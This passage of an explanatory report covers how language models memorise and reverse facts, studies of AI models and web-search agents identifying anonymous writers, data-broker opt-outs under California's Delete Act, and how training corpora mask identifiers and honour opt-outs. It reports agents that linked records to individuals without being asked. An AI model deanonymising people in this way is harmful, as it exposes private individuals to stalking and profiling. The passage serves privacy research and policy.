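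The protection also depends on how developers train their models. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each passage twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already reported that GLM, which has a different training objective from Meta's Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

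*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. In one, a masked-word model can use the text on both sides of a gap. In the other, an ordinary model sees a passage with gaps and then must reproduce it in full. The models saw most facts in both orders, and the researchers tested them on facts they had seen in only one.

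| Correct answers to reversed questions | Next-word training | Masked-word model | Next-word training with masked passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

When the researchers stopped hiding the item that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero in all three tests. In effect, a model learned to get from the number to the name only if training had sometimes made it predict the name. The models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse also looked no more alike than for many pairs of different facts, which suggests that the models stored the two directions separately. However, the models were small, and the test for a link between the two directions could detect only simple links. If larger models work the same way, a developer who weakens a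 model's ability to produce Abney's number from her name may leave intact its ability to produce her name from the number.

According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), reversing a fact is a fair test only if the original fact supports the reversed question. From "Ruth Abney's number is 555-0142", we can infer whose number it is, assuming she doesn't share the line. But we can't infer who a given treasurer is from "Ruth Abney is a treasurer", and a model that always answered "Ruth Abney" would be wrong about thousands of people.

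The reversal curse applies only to what a model has learned in training. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so a chatbot that has just fetched the swimming club's page can name the person who answers 555-0142.

### From a piece of writing to a person

People now ask language models to identify someone from much vaguer clues than a telephone number, such as a few paragraphs of anonymous writing. A model can infer facts about the writer from the text, recall someone from its training data who fits, or search the web for a match. Each method requires different safeguards, so it matters which one an experiment tested.

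A model can infer personal details about a writer even if its training data contained nothing about them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of whether models could infer personal attributes, such as location, occupation and income, from text in a prompt. They could, and neither anonymising the text nor alignment training prevented it. Removing Abney's page from the corpus would not stop a model from guessing her town from a remark about local roads. The guess might also be wrong, just as a reader of Thelma Arnold's medical searches could have drawn the wrong conclusion about her.

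*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on recall. In the study, models had to name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews, so the model can't have memorised them with their authors' names and had to connect them with what it had learned from the reviewers' other work. It also gave the correct username for 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users, though a username is often a pseudonym.

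These figures describe people who write a great deal in public. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, identified 92 per cent of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, 20 per cent by authors it had rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown authors. This kind of recall poses little risk to a treasurer whose name appears on one contact page, but more to a prolific blogger. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting the blog would not change any model that had already trained on it.

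The reversal curse seems like it should prevent a model from going from a text to its author. Models can sometimes do this anyway, possibly because a model that reasons before it answers can think of candidates and then check each one forwards, from the name to how that person writes. This is consistent with the effect of extra reasoning on Fable 5.2, whose accuracy on Reddit users it rated only a little familiar rose from 8 per cent at low effort to 38 per cent at maximum effort. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation, and the training text may instead contain many names that come after their owners' words.

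*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested four models with and without a search tool to separate recall from web search. The models tried to identify the people behind 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person, with names and other direct identifiers removed. Without search, three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people. With search, two of those three identified 47 to 48 per cent, matching the best systems in the study. All the people had invited questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so the rates would probably be lower for the general public.

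Wen and Li also tried the usual defence of masking names of people, places and organisations. They masked a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3 per cent of them. Instructing models to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search.

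Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent), and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. They also ran a more realistic test on published interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but the researchers had no official list of names to check against.

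AI agents can also do better than older matching programs on structured data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) re-examined the Netflix ratings and found that, when the least information was available, agents identified 79.2 per cent of people, compared with 56.0 per cent for a conventional method. In the study's other tests, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone.

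Skilled investigators could already follow most of these clues. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models matter here mainly because they make the work cheap. Their agent cost between one and four dollars per profile and took minutes to do what might take a person hours. The tedium of searching a printed telephone book by number had protected the people listed in it in the same way, until AnyWho made the search easy. AT&T could have left out the box for entering telephone numbers. The operator of a chatbot has a harder choice, because users can split a request to identify somebody into summarising, searching and comparing, all of which are everyday requests.

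## Opt-out removal from data brokers and California's deletion platform

The opt-out that Lexis-Nexis offered in 1996 removed people only from P-TRAK. Someone who wants to leave such databases today has to deal with many more companies, known as data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who didn't give it to them directly. More than 650 had registered in California by October 2026, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. The brokers most visible to the public are people-search sites like ZabaSearch, some of which charge for the full profile.

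### One request to a people-search site

Joan Pruitt, who had the telephone company delete her record in the earlier example, might still appear on a people-search site. To opt out, she has to find her profile, show that it is hers, and hope the site matches her request to the right record.

In *What to Expect When You're Accessing* (2024), Take, Young and colleagues went through this process on 20 popular sites, using the profiles the sites had already compiled on four of the researchers. They sent removal requests to ten of the sites. Seven asked for the profile's web address, and nine verified the request through an e-mail address or telephone number.

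Sites have a good reason to check who is asking, since otherwise anyone could remove anyone else. But some checked against their own faulty records. Intelius offered to message the contact details it had on file, which were wrong for every researcher it listed, so they had to write to customer support instead. MyLife rejected one request, probably because the researcher had moved to another state, and accepted it when the researcher gave the old address. Whitepages, by contrast, showed the profile's full details during removal, so an impostor could use the form to get Pruitt's number.

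Once the profile is gone, Pruitt can't tell whether the company has deleted her data or only suppressed it. Take and colleagues counted a removal as successful if the site stopped displaying the information. BeenVerified later told one of the researchers that it no longer had the data, but it tells people who opt out that it keeps some information to prevent a new listing.

### Why a broker has to remember whom it removed

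Like the telephone company, a people-search site needs a suppression list to keep Pruitt from returning with a supplier's next file. The list has to hold enough to tell her apart from other people. Suppose that she shares a name, a house and a telephone line with her daughter. The site deletes the mother's record at her request, and a month later both women arrive in a new file:

| Person | Name | Date of birth | ZIP code | Telephone |
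|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Joan Pruitt | 12 March 1958 | 95811 | 555-0116 |
| Daughter | Joan Pruitt | 4 July 1986 | 95811 | 555-0116 |

If a mother and daughter have the same name and the suppression list contains only the mother's name, the site will also block the daughter, who never opted out and may want old friends to find her. Adding the ZIP code or telephone number doesn't help because they share those too. Only their dates of birth differ, so the site has to keep the mother's to exclude her without excluding her daughter.

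A Social Security number would separate them even more reliably. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Opt-Out/Opt-In Request* form makes the number optional but calls it "the most precise way to identify persons for information suppression". Lexis-Nexis hid Social Security numbers from P-TRAK's users, but a person's number is also one of the best tools for keeping that person out of a database.

Suppliers' files are often incomplete. If the new record for the mother has no date of birth, the site risks either listing her again or blocking her daughter. Some sites have mixed people up before anyone asks to be removed. PeekYou, which gathers social media accounts, had merged two of the researchers with strangers who shared their first names. Its opt-out form accepted only profiles of a single person, so neither could opt out, while a third researcher with a separate profile could.

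### How often removal works

Take and colleagues also tested whether one request could remove a person's profile from several sites. They first asked only Intelius, BeenVerified, PeopleFinders and Whitepages to remove their profiles, and ten other sites then dropped the profiles too. Four groups controlled 14 of the 20 sites. Of those 14, only Intelius told people that its removal form would also cover its sister sites.

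When the researchers searched again two months after the first requests, none of the profiles they had removed had come back. However, two months may be too short to catch a yearly or half-yearly reload, and people in earlier interviews had described their information returning. The researchers with more common names could not check BeenVerified and its sister site PeopleLooker without paying, because the results behind the paywall might have been for them or their namesakes.

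Other companies sell removal as a service. Take and colleagues cite earlier research that found these services work only while the customer keeps paying. Three of the people-search sites linked to such a service after taking a removal request. The researchers saw this as consistent with an earlier suspicion that the two businesses benefit each other, since people would have little reason to pay for removal if they had only one site to leave.

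### Procedures that discourage people

A site can honour every opt-out request and still keep most people listed if requests are tedious enough to make. In its *Request for declaration regarding fairness of opt-out methods* (2009), the World Privacy Forum complained to the FTC about four brokers that advertised their opt-outs online but made people use the post. PublicRecordsNow and USA People Search required people to write their own letters. US Search had an online form that people had to fill in, print and post. For one of its opt-outs, Acxiom made people request a form, wait for it to arrive by post, and send it back.

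The FTC had already listed such methods as unreasonable in a rule on sharing data between affiliated companies. The rule didn't apply to people-search sites, but the World Privacy Forum argued that the same standard should. It pointed out that competitors offered online opt-outs, and that a delay of weeks could endanger someone hiding from a stalker.

Its evidence on whether the opt-outs worked was thinner and consisted of complaints individuals had sent to the FTC. One person found US Search still selling their information a year after they opted out, apparently with details from the opt-out request added. Take and colleagues later saw something similar on MyLife, where a researcher's paid report included an e-mail address the researcher had used to search the site. Only four of the ten sites they sent removal requests to promised not to use the information in a request for any other purpose.

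Brokers can also make the opt-out page hard to find. Reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to hide the pages from Google search (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*).

### California's Delete Act

California's legislature passed the Delete Act in 2023 to replace these separate procedures with a single request. The Act required CalPrivacy to build a website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public on 1 January 2026. Four states have laws on data brokers, but only California has such a tool, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* (2026).

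Only California residents can use the state's deletion platform. They prove their residency once, through another state agency, and enter details such as their names, date of birth, ZIP codes, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers. They don't have to prove anything to individual brokers or find out which brokers hold their data.

The Act covers any business that knowingly collects and sells to third parties the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. Under CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* regulations, a direct relationship exists only if a person has intentionally dealt with the business to use its products or find out about them. Sending a deletion request doesn't count, so these requests don't exempt a broker from the Act. A business that has a direct relationship with its customers is still a broker for any information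 about them that it collected elsewhere and sells.

### Matching by hash

The platform has to let brokers identify the people who want their data deleted without giving them a new list of names and telephone numbers. It therefore hashes each detail, turning it into a fixed-length code. The same input always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches with the platform's codes.

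CalPrivacy's *Getting ready for deletion request processing* (2026) gives the steps. The broker first puts its records into a standard format, so that "Joan" becomes "joan" and 12 March 1958 becomes "19580312". For lists that combine several details, it hashes each one, joins the codes end to end, and hashes the result:

code = hash( hash(joan) + hash(pruitt) + hash(19580312) + hash(95811) )

The platform has six lists. One uses name, birth date and ZIP code. The others use an e-mail address, a telephone number, a phone's advertising ID, a television's ID, or a name with a vehicle identification number. A broker has to download every list that corresponds to details in its records, but if two lists would match exactly the same people, it needs only one of them.

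CalPrivacy's draft rules required a broker to act when more than half of the details in a combination matched. In the Pruitts' case, the mother's request would also have affected her daughter, who shares her first name, last name and ZIP code, three of the four details. After public objections, the agency raised the threshold to 100 per cent (CalPrivacy, *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest*, 2025). Under the final rule, the combined code matches only the mother.

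The telephone list still matches both women. When one identifier matches several people, the broker must stop selling or sharing the data of all of them but may keep it. The broker would therefore stop selling or sharing the daughter's data without her having asked, but it would not delete her record just because she shares a telephone line.

Exact matching makes brokers more likely to miss records that belong to the person making the request. A record for "Joan M. Pruitt" or one with a misprinted birth date produces a different code than the one in her request, so the broker will report no match. The platform reduces the problem by letting people enter several versions of their details. If Pruitt gives two first names and two ZIP codes, the platform generates all four combinations.

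Hashing protects the data less than CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* implies when it calls the data "inaccessible to anyone in the State". There are only 10 billion ten-digit telephone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Anyone with the list could build a table of these hashes and look up the number behind each entry. Hashing keeps a casual reader of the file from seeing the numbers, but people depend on the rule against using the list for any other purpose to protect them from a determined broker.

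### The 45-day cycle

Since 1 August 2026, every broker has had to download its lists at least once every 45 days. It then has up to 45 days to process the requests and report the results, so Pruitt might wait 90 days to learn what happened. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* sets out what the broker must do in each case:

| Result of the comparison | What the broker does | Status shown to the person |
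|---|---|---|
| One person matches | Deletes all non-exempt information, including inferences | Deleted |
| Several people share the identifier | Stops selling or sharing their data | Opted out |
| A person matches but the law exempts all the data | Keeps the data | Exempt |
| Nobody matches | Keeps the identifiers and checks new data against them | Not found |

Under the last row, a broker with no data on Pruitt must start keeping a record of her, in case a supplier sends her details later. CalPrivacy's draft had left this unclear, and the agency added wording to keep brokers from discarding unmatched identifiers. These identifiers form a suppression list that brokers must check new records against before selling them, so Pruitt doesn't have to repeat her request. Brokers may keep only the minimum information needed for this purpose.

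California has since applied the same idea to other businesses. Under the state's general privacy law, a company that received a deletion request could keep information it had obtained from third parties. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes an amendment that ends this exception from 1 January 2027 and expressly allows companies to keep suppression lists.

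### First results and enforcement

More than 155,000 people had submitted requests by January 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *California gives residents new control over who profits from their personal data* (2026). By early October, more than 550,000 had signed up. CalPrivacy reports that for 99 per cent of these people, at least one broker had deleted their information, and for 70 per cent, 100 or more brokers had.

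These figures are early and based on the brokers' own reports. CalPrivacy attributes them to the "first three months" of processing, but only about two months had passed since 1 August. A broker that made its first download on the 14 September deadline had until 29 October to report, so some results were probably still missing. A hundred brokers is less than a sixth of those registered, but many of the others may never have had a record of the person. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many did.

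The Act requires data brokers to undergo an outside audit every three years from January 2028. In November, Appel reported in *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers* (2026) that CalPrivacy had proposed rules for these audits. The agency also plans to review how brokers handled the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026).

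A broker that fails to register owes $200 a day in penalties, and one that fails to delete data on request owes $200 a day for each person. Ignoring 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could cost $6 million.

So far, the known penalties are much smaller and concern other failings. In August 2026, the agency's board approved a settlement, *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026), with a Virginia company that advertised more than 200 million professional contacts and had failed to register as required. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker, evidently the same one, was fined $36,400, equal to 182 days at the standard rate. The company also agreed to honour requests made through the platform. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes another settlement, with an Iowa broker accused of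 failing to register and of demanding unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. The World Privacy Forum had made a similar complaint in 2009.

### Public records and exempt data

Brokers may keep information that a person gave them directly and publicly available information, such as government records. They may also keep data that certain other laws regulate. PPC Land's *California approves regulations for data broker deletion platform* lists the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and laws on insurance and medical information. Because federal agencies have applied the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act to credit headers, the kind of data in P-TRAK may well be exempt.

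The exemption for public information, which resembles a gap in the 1997 industry principles, matters most for people-search sites. When the California researcher on Take and colleagues' team requested a copy of their own data from Spokeo, the company replied that its sources included telephone books, social networks and property listings, and that state privacy law did not cover such information. A site that takes the same view of deletion requests could answer "exempt" and leave much of a profile online. Pruitt could then complain to CalPrivacy that the site was interpreting the exemption too broadly, but the platform would not resolve the dispute.

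### Language-model developers

The Delete Act treats developers of language models mainly as possible customers of data brokers. When brokers register, they must disclose whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI systems in the past year, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* page. The agency has found incorrect information in some registrations, and *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that even honest mistakes can bring a fine of $200 a day.

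A developer would itself count as a data broker if it met the definition that applies to any other business. A developer that sold a file of personal details compiled from the web could easily meet it. It is less clear whether one that only trains a model on web pages would. Such a developer collects information about people with whom it has no direct relationship, such as Ruth Abney, but it is doubtful that selling access to a model amounts to selling her telephone number. The developer could also argue that the swimming club had already made the number public.

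Even a developer that had to register would find the platform's instructions hard to carry out, because they are written for companies with records of names, birth dates and telephone numbers that can be hashed and compared. A developer could search its training corpus for telephone numbers this way, but the model's weights contain no records to hash.

The more immediate problem is data that brokers have already sold. A broker that deletes Pruitt's record must tell its service providers and contractors to delete it too, but CalPrivacy's instructions include no step for recalling copies from customers. The platform also sends Pruitt's request to any customer that is a registered broker. However, if an unregistered developer bought the file in July and trained a model on it, her August request does not reach the file or the model.

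## Masking identifiers and honouring opt-outs in training corpora

Developers can mask identifiers in a training corpus and leave out pages or files whose owners have opted out, much as the telephone company edited its directory. However, the person who can opt out of a corpus is often not the person the text describes.

Outsiders can check how developers masked identifiers and honoured opt-outs for only a few models. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that OpenAI and Google sold access to GPT-4 and Gemini without disclosing how they developed them, and that many developers who publish weights don't disclose their training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) add in *Apertus* that such developers often reveal little about the data beyond the number of tokens. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from projects that published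 their data or the means to rebuild it, including The Stack (a collection of computer code), the corpus of the Swiss language model Apertus, and CommonPool (a collection of captioned images).

### Finding identifiers in running text

The simplest way to mask identifiers is with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the format of a string. For a local American telephone number, the pattern might be three digits, a hyphen and four digits. The software checks every run of eight characters in the text against the pattern. On a swimming club's page, it finds 555-0142 and replaces it with "[telephone]". It misses "555 0142" unless the developer adds a second pattern, and it replaces any part number in a catalogue that has the same format.

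Patterns are fast, and an e-mail address looks much the same in any language. But names have no fixed format, so finding "Ruth Abney" takes a learned detector, usually a small language model that recognises identifiers from their context. Developers build and use one in four steps:

1. People mark the names, numbers and other identifiers in sample texts.
2. The detector reads a sample and gives each token a probability for each category, such as "name", "e-mail address" or "none of these".
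3. The training program compares these probabilities with the human labels and adjusts the detector's weights.
4. The developer runs the trained detector over the whole corpus and masks each run of tokens whose probability for some category exceeds a chosen threshold.

Because the detector uses the words on both sides of a token, it can learn that a name often follows "call the treasurer" and that "Abney Road" is probably a street. It works best on text that resembles its samples, so developers may need new labels for each language and type of document. *Redakto* (2026), for example, describes three detectors trained to find 14 categories of personal data in German e-mail, using 175,000 messages.

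### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a detector's errors:

precision = correct matches ÷ all matches

recall = correct matches ÷ all the identifiers in the text

A detector with low recall leaves identifiers in the corpus, and one with low precision masks harmless text. If a corpus contains 100 million private telephone numbers, a detector with 95 per cent recall leaves 5 million of them for the model to train on.

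Precision depends heavily on what else is in the corpus. Suppose the same corpus also contains 10 billion harmless strings that look like telephone numbers, such as timestamps and part numbers, and the detector flags 1 per cent of them. That adds 100 million false matches to the 95 million correct ones, so precision is 95 ÷ 195, or about 49 per cent. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the detector will then miss more private numbers.

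### The detector behind StarCoder

BigCode, an open research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built The Stack from public repositories, or project folders, on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Programmers often leave their names and e-mail addresses in the files, and sometimes passwords or keys, the long random strings that give a program access to an online service.

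For its first model, BigCode searched only for e-mail addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and keys. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that the software flagged ordinary words like "password" as keys, and mistook hashes for keys because both look like gibberish. To avoid corrupting files, the developers stopped removing keys from any file that mentioned "sha" or "hash" in more than 2 per cent of its lines, so any real keys in those files stayed.

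For the next model, StarCoder, the project trained its own detector. It recruited 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark identifiers in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, *StarCoder*, 2023). They marked 22,950 items, including names, usernames, e-mail addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords. They also looked for ID numbers, but found only 53 per cent of them, and about half of the items they marked as ID numbers were wrong, so the researchers dropped that category.

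Li and colleagues built the detector from a small model of 125 million weights that had learned to fill in hidden tokens, mostly in code. They then trained it on the files the workers had labelled. Those files contained few keys and passwords, so they also used earlier detectors to label another 18,000 files and added the confident predictions to the training examples. Many of the predicted keys and passwords were wrong, so they kept only those with a word such as "key" or "pwd" in the preceding 100 characters.

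They tested the result on 4,000 labelled files and compared it with the older patterns:

| Identifier | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | Learned detector: precision | Learned detector: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 96.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| IP address | 71.3% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Key | 3.6% | 49.2% | 62.4% | 80.8% |
| Name | Not covered | Not covered | 86.5% | 97.4% |
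| Password | Not covered | Not covered | 70.9% | 96.0% |
| Username | Not covered | Not covered | 52.2% | 74.8% |

The learned detector was barely better than a pattern at finding e-mail addresses. It was much better at finding keys, since the patterns produced about 27 false matches for every real key, but the detector still missed nearly a fifth of the real keys. It detected usernames so poorly that the researchers didn't use it to mask them.

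The real error rates may be higher than those in the table. When Li and colleagues checked 300 files by hand, they found that the crowd workers had marked 89 per cent of the names. The detector's 97.4 per cent recall covers only names the workers had marked. If the detector also missed every name the workers missed, it found about 87 per cent of all names (0.974 × 0.89). Precision was probably lower on the full corpus, because the researchers had chosen more than half of the labelled files for containing likely identifiers.

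Before running the detector on the full corpus, the researchers added rules to reduce false matches. The detector ignored names without a space, for example, so it would mask "Ruth Abney" but leave "Ruth". It replaced names, e-mail addresses, keys and passwords with placeholders showing the type of item removed. It replaced each IP address with one of five made-up private addresses, which keeps the code in a valid format.

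In GitHub's discussion threads, the researchers replaced each participant's username with a number that applied only within that thread. The numbers preserve who is answering whom within a thread but, unlike AOL's account numbers, don't link a person's comments across threads. Usernames of people who were mentioned but had not taken part stayed in the text. The researchers also discarded threads in other languages, because the detector could not find names in them accurately enough.

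Checking 815 gigabytes of data with the detector took 800 GPU-hours (hours of processor time on graphics chips), compared with 320,256 to train the base version of StarCoder. Labelling required more human effort, and BigCode paid the crowd workers $39,000, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). Labelling also created a new privacy risk, because the labelled files gather thousands of people's names and passwords in one place, with each item marked. BigCode therefore gives access only to researchers it has approved.

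None of this would have protected Ruth Abney's telephone number. If the swimming club's page had been in The Stack, the detector would probably have masked her name but left 555-0142 visible, because nobody had trained it to detect telephone numbers.

### Removing duplicates

A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its corpus, so removing copies also protects people. Exact copies are easy to find by hashing whole files, but two copies of a page often differ in a date or a heading. Developers therefore look for near-duplicates by breaking each file into short overlapping runs of words and measuring how many runs two files share:

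similarity = runs found in both files ÷ runs found in either file

If two pages each have 100 different runs of words and share 90 of them, their similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or about 0.82. Li and colleagues used runs of five words and treated files as duplicates at a similarity of 0.7, so they would have kept only one of these pages.

Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of files would take far too long. MinHash avoids this by hashing all the runs in a file and keeping only the smallest code. The chance that two files have the same smallest code equals their similarity. By repeating this with many hash functions, a program can estimate the similarity from a short list of codes for each file, and it needs to compare only files whose lists partly agree. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) used 256 codes per file and a stricter threshold of 0.85, and still found that 38.6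 per cent of the files, and more than half of the data by volume, were near-duplicates.

Removing near-duplicates also made the models better. A small model trained on the Python files solved 27 per cent of a set of programming problems within 100 attempts. When Kocetkov and colleagues removed the near-duplicates before training, it solved 37 per cent. Developers therefore have a reason to remove near-duplicates even if they don't care about privacy. But removal helps Abney only against copies of the same page. If the club also prints her number in a newsletter article, the corpus keeps both the article and the contact page because they are too different to count as duplicates.

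### Opting out of The Stack

BigCode at first included only code with permissive licences in The Stack. These licences let others reuse code with few restrictions, and the project treated them as a sign that the author was willing to share. But many authors had chosen their licences before language models could write code, so the project also let them opt out. The second version of The Stack relies more on the opt-out, because Lozhkov and colleagues added files with no licence.

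At first, an author who wanted to opt out had to fill in a form and then post a request from their GitHub account, and BigCode's staff checked each request by hand. The project later reduced this to a few clicks. A search tool called "Am I in The Stack" showed authors which of their repositories were in the corpus and gave them a link for sending a removal request through GitHub. Software could check the request by matching its username to the repository's owner, so BigCode did not need an old address or date of birth, as the people-search sites did.

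After a valid request, BigCode removed the author's repositories from the next version of The Stack. It kept the request and a pointer to the code, in effect a suppression list, so that the code would not return in later versions. Version 1.1, released in December 2022, left out the first group of repositories. Version 1.2, released in March 2023, left out those whose owners had asked to opt out by February, and BigCode trained StarCoder on that version. Kocetkov and colleagues had planned an update every three months.

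People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, according to Hughes and colleagues. Anyone who downloads it must agree to replace old copies with the latest usable version and to impose the same terms on anyone they share it with. These terms go further than the rules for California's data brokers, which include no step for recalling data already sold. But they depend on users keeping their promise, and they do not change models that users have already trained.

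An opt-out request may not remove all of an author's code, because a permissive licence allows other people to copy it into their own repositories. Only a repository's owner can opt it out, so the author cannot use the opt-out to remove those copies. A person whose address appears in another programmer's file has to e-mail the project instead.

Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. Hughes and colleagues describe interviews and workshops with 50 participants, none of whom wanted to remove their code, though they liked being able to check whether it was included. People who did opt out gave reasons such as personal information in their code, the lack of payment, and a belief that the project should have asked first. The workshops took place at events on open data and data rights, where people were likely to learn about the tool for checking. The low number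 of opt-outs is weak evidence of what programmers who never heard of the tool would have wanted.

### Applying new opt-outs to old web pages

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to list which crawlers should stay away from which pages. Many began to block AI crawlers in 2023, but training corpora also include pages collected years earlier. Developers who respect robots.txt usually check only the version in place at the time of the crawl.

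Hernández-Cano and colleagues, mostly from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, applied recent opt-outs to older pages when they prepared the training data for Apertus. They took the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that contributed the most text to two large web corpora, and fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked pages from all the crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages.

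The method misses some sites that a person might expect it to cover. A local swimming club's website may well be too small to rank among the top million, in which case nobody checked its robots.txt file. If the file was unavailable, for instance because the site had closed, the developers treated the old pages as usable. A club that took its whole website offline to protect its members would therefore have protected them less than one that kept the site and blocked the crawlers. Either decision is the club's, so Abney can only ask it to act for her.

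Apertus also masks identifiers, but only e-mail addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers. It uses patterns rather than a learned detector. Patterns suit a corpus in more than 1,800 languages, since few of those languages have labelled examples of names. They also take less computation. At StarCoder's rate, a learned detector would need about 98,000 GPU-hours for every 100 terabytes, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues had to process hundreds of terabytes. They did not mask anything in the mathematics and code, where patterns too often match harmless strings. Their masking would have left both the name and the telephone number in the sentence about Abney.

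A change to the training method provides some further protection. The developers left about 2 per cent of the 15 trillion training tokens (0.3 trillion) out of the loss, so the model was never trained to predict them. When the model recites a passage, it tends to go wrong at one of these omitted tokens. To test this, the developers planted passages from old books in the corpus up to 128 times each, and found that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall. It probably protects short identifiers less well. If the omitted tokens are chosen at random, a four-token telephone number has only about an 8 per cent chance of containing one (1 − 0.98⁴).

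### What an audit found in CommonPool

Developers can report which identifiers they masked in a corpus, but someone has to search the finished corpus to find any they missed. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images with captions from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. Developers use CommonPool to train models that connect images with text, and it and its smaller subsets had been downloaded over 2 million times.

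The people who compiled CommonPool knew that it probably contained sensitive data. Their main protection was face-detection software, which allows the download program to blur faces. In their tests, the software had a recall of 90.5 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for Amazon's commercial alternative. Users can turn the blurring off. CommonPool also includes the position of every detected face so that it can be blurred, but this information can also help someone collect faces.

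Hong and colleagues examined a random sample of 12.8 million items, a thousandth of the dataset. They extracted the text in the images and searched it and the captions using keywords and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines pattern matching with a learned detector. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions, but many of its matches were wrong, and it labelled random digits as account numbers. So they used it only to find candidates, which they checked by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and children's birth certificates.

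The researchers examined CVs most thoroughly. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible CV that didn't look fake. They then searched the web for each person and kept the 168 CVs in which at least three details, such as a job title and a university, matched a public profile or news article. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole of CommonPool, and allowing for sampling error, the researchers put the number between 136,000 and 200,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the keywords missed some CVs and not everyone has a public profile.

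Researchers checked CommonPool's face blurring by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's software had found none. Inspection showed that 854 of these contained real people, and the rest were drawings or mistakes. At that rate, the blurring would have missed faces in 100 million to 119 million images across the full collection. Most of the faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, too small to recognize easily, but some were clear and came with a name.

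Information also turned up where the compilers may not have thought to look. Cameras can store a picture's location in the image file, and CommonPool's download program extracts these details. The researchers checked 5,000 images with a location field and found exact coordinates in 28.6 per cent. About 6 per cent of those also contained someone's full name. P-TRAK had a similar problem when bankruptcies appeared under "previous address".

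Deletion works differently in CommonPool than in The Stack because CommonPool contains links to images rather than the images. If Pruitt removes her CV from a website, people who download CommonPool afterwards will not get it from that link. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in the sample no longer worked. But the captions remain, people who already downloaded the image still have it, and the same image may be on another site. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number to a military document apparently posted by an account in the person's name. A second website had copied the document, and CommonPool linked to that copy.

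People can also search for their data with an opt-out tool on the website that distributes CommonPool, but they first have to know that the collection exists. The download program follows refusals attached to individual images but ignores a site's robots.txt. An earlier collection, LAION-5B, had creators who took even less responsibility. When someone found their medical records through it and asked for the images to be removed, one of its creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible.

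### Can a filter recognise personal data?

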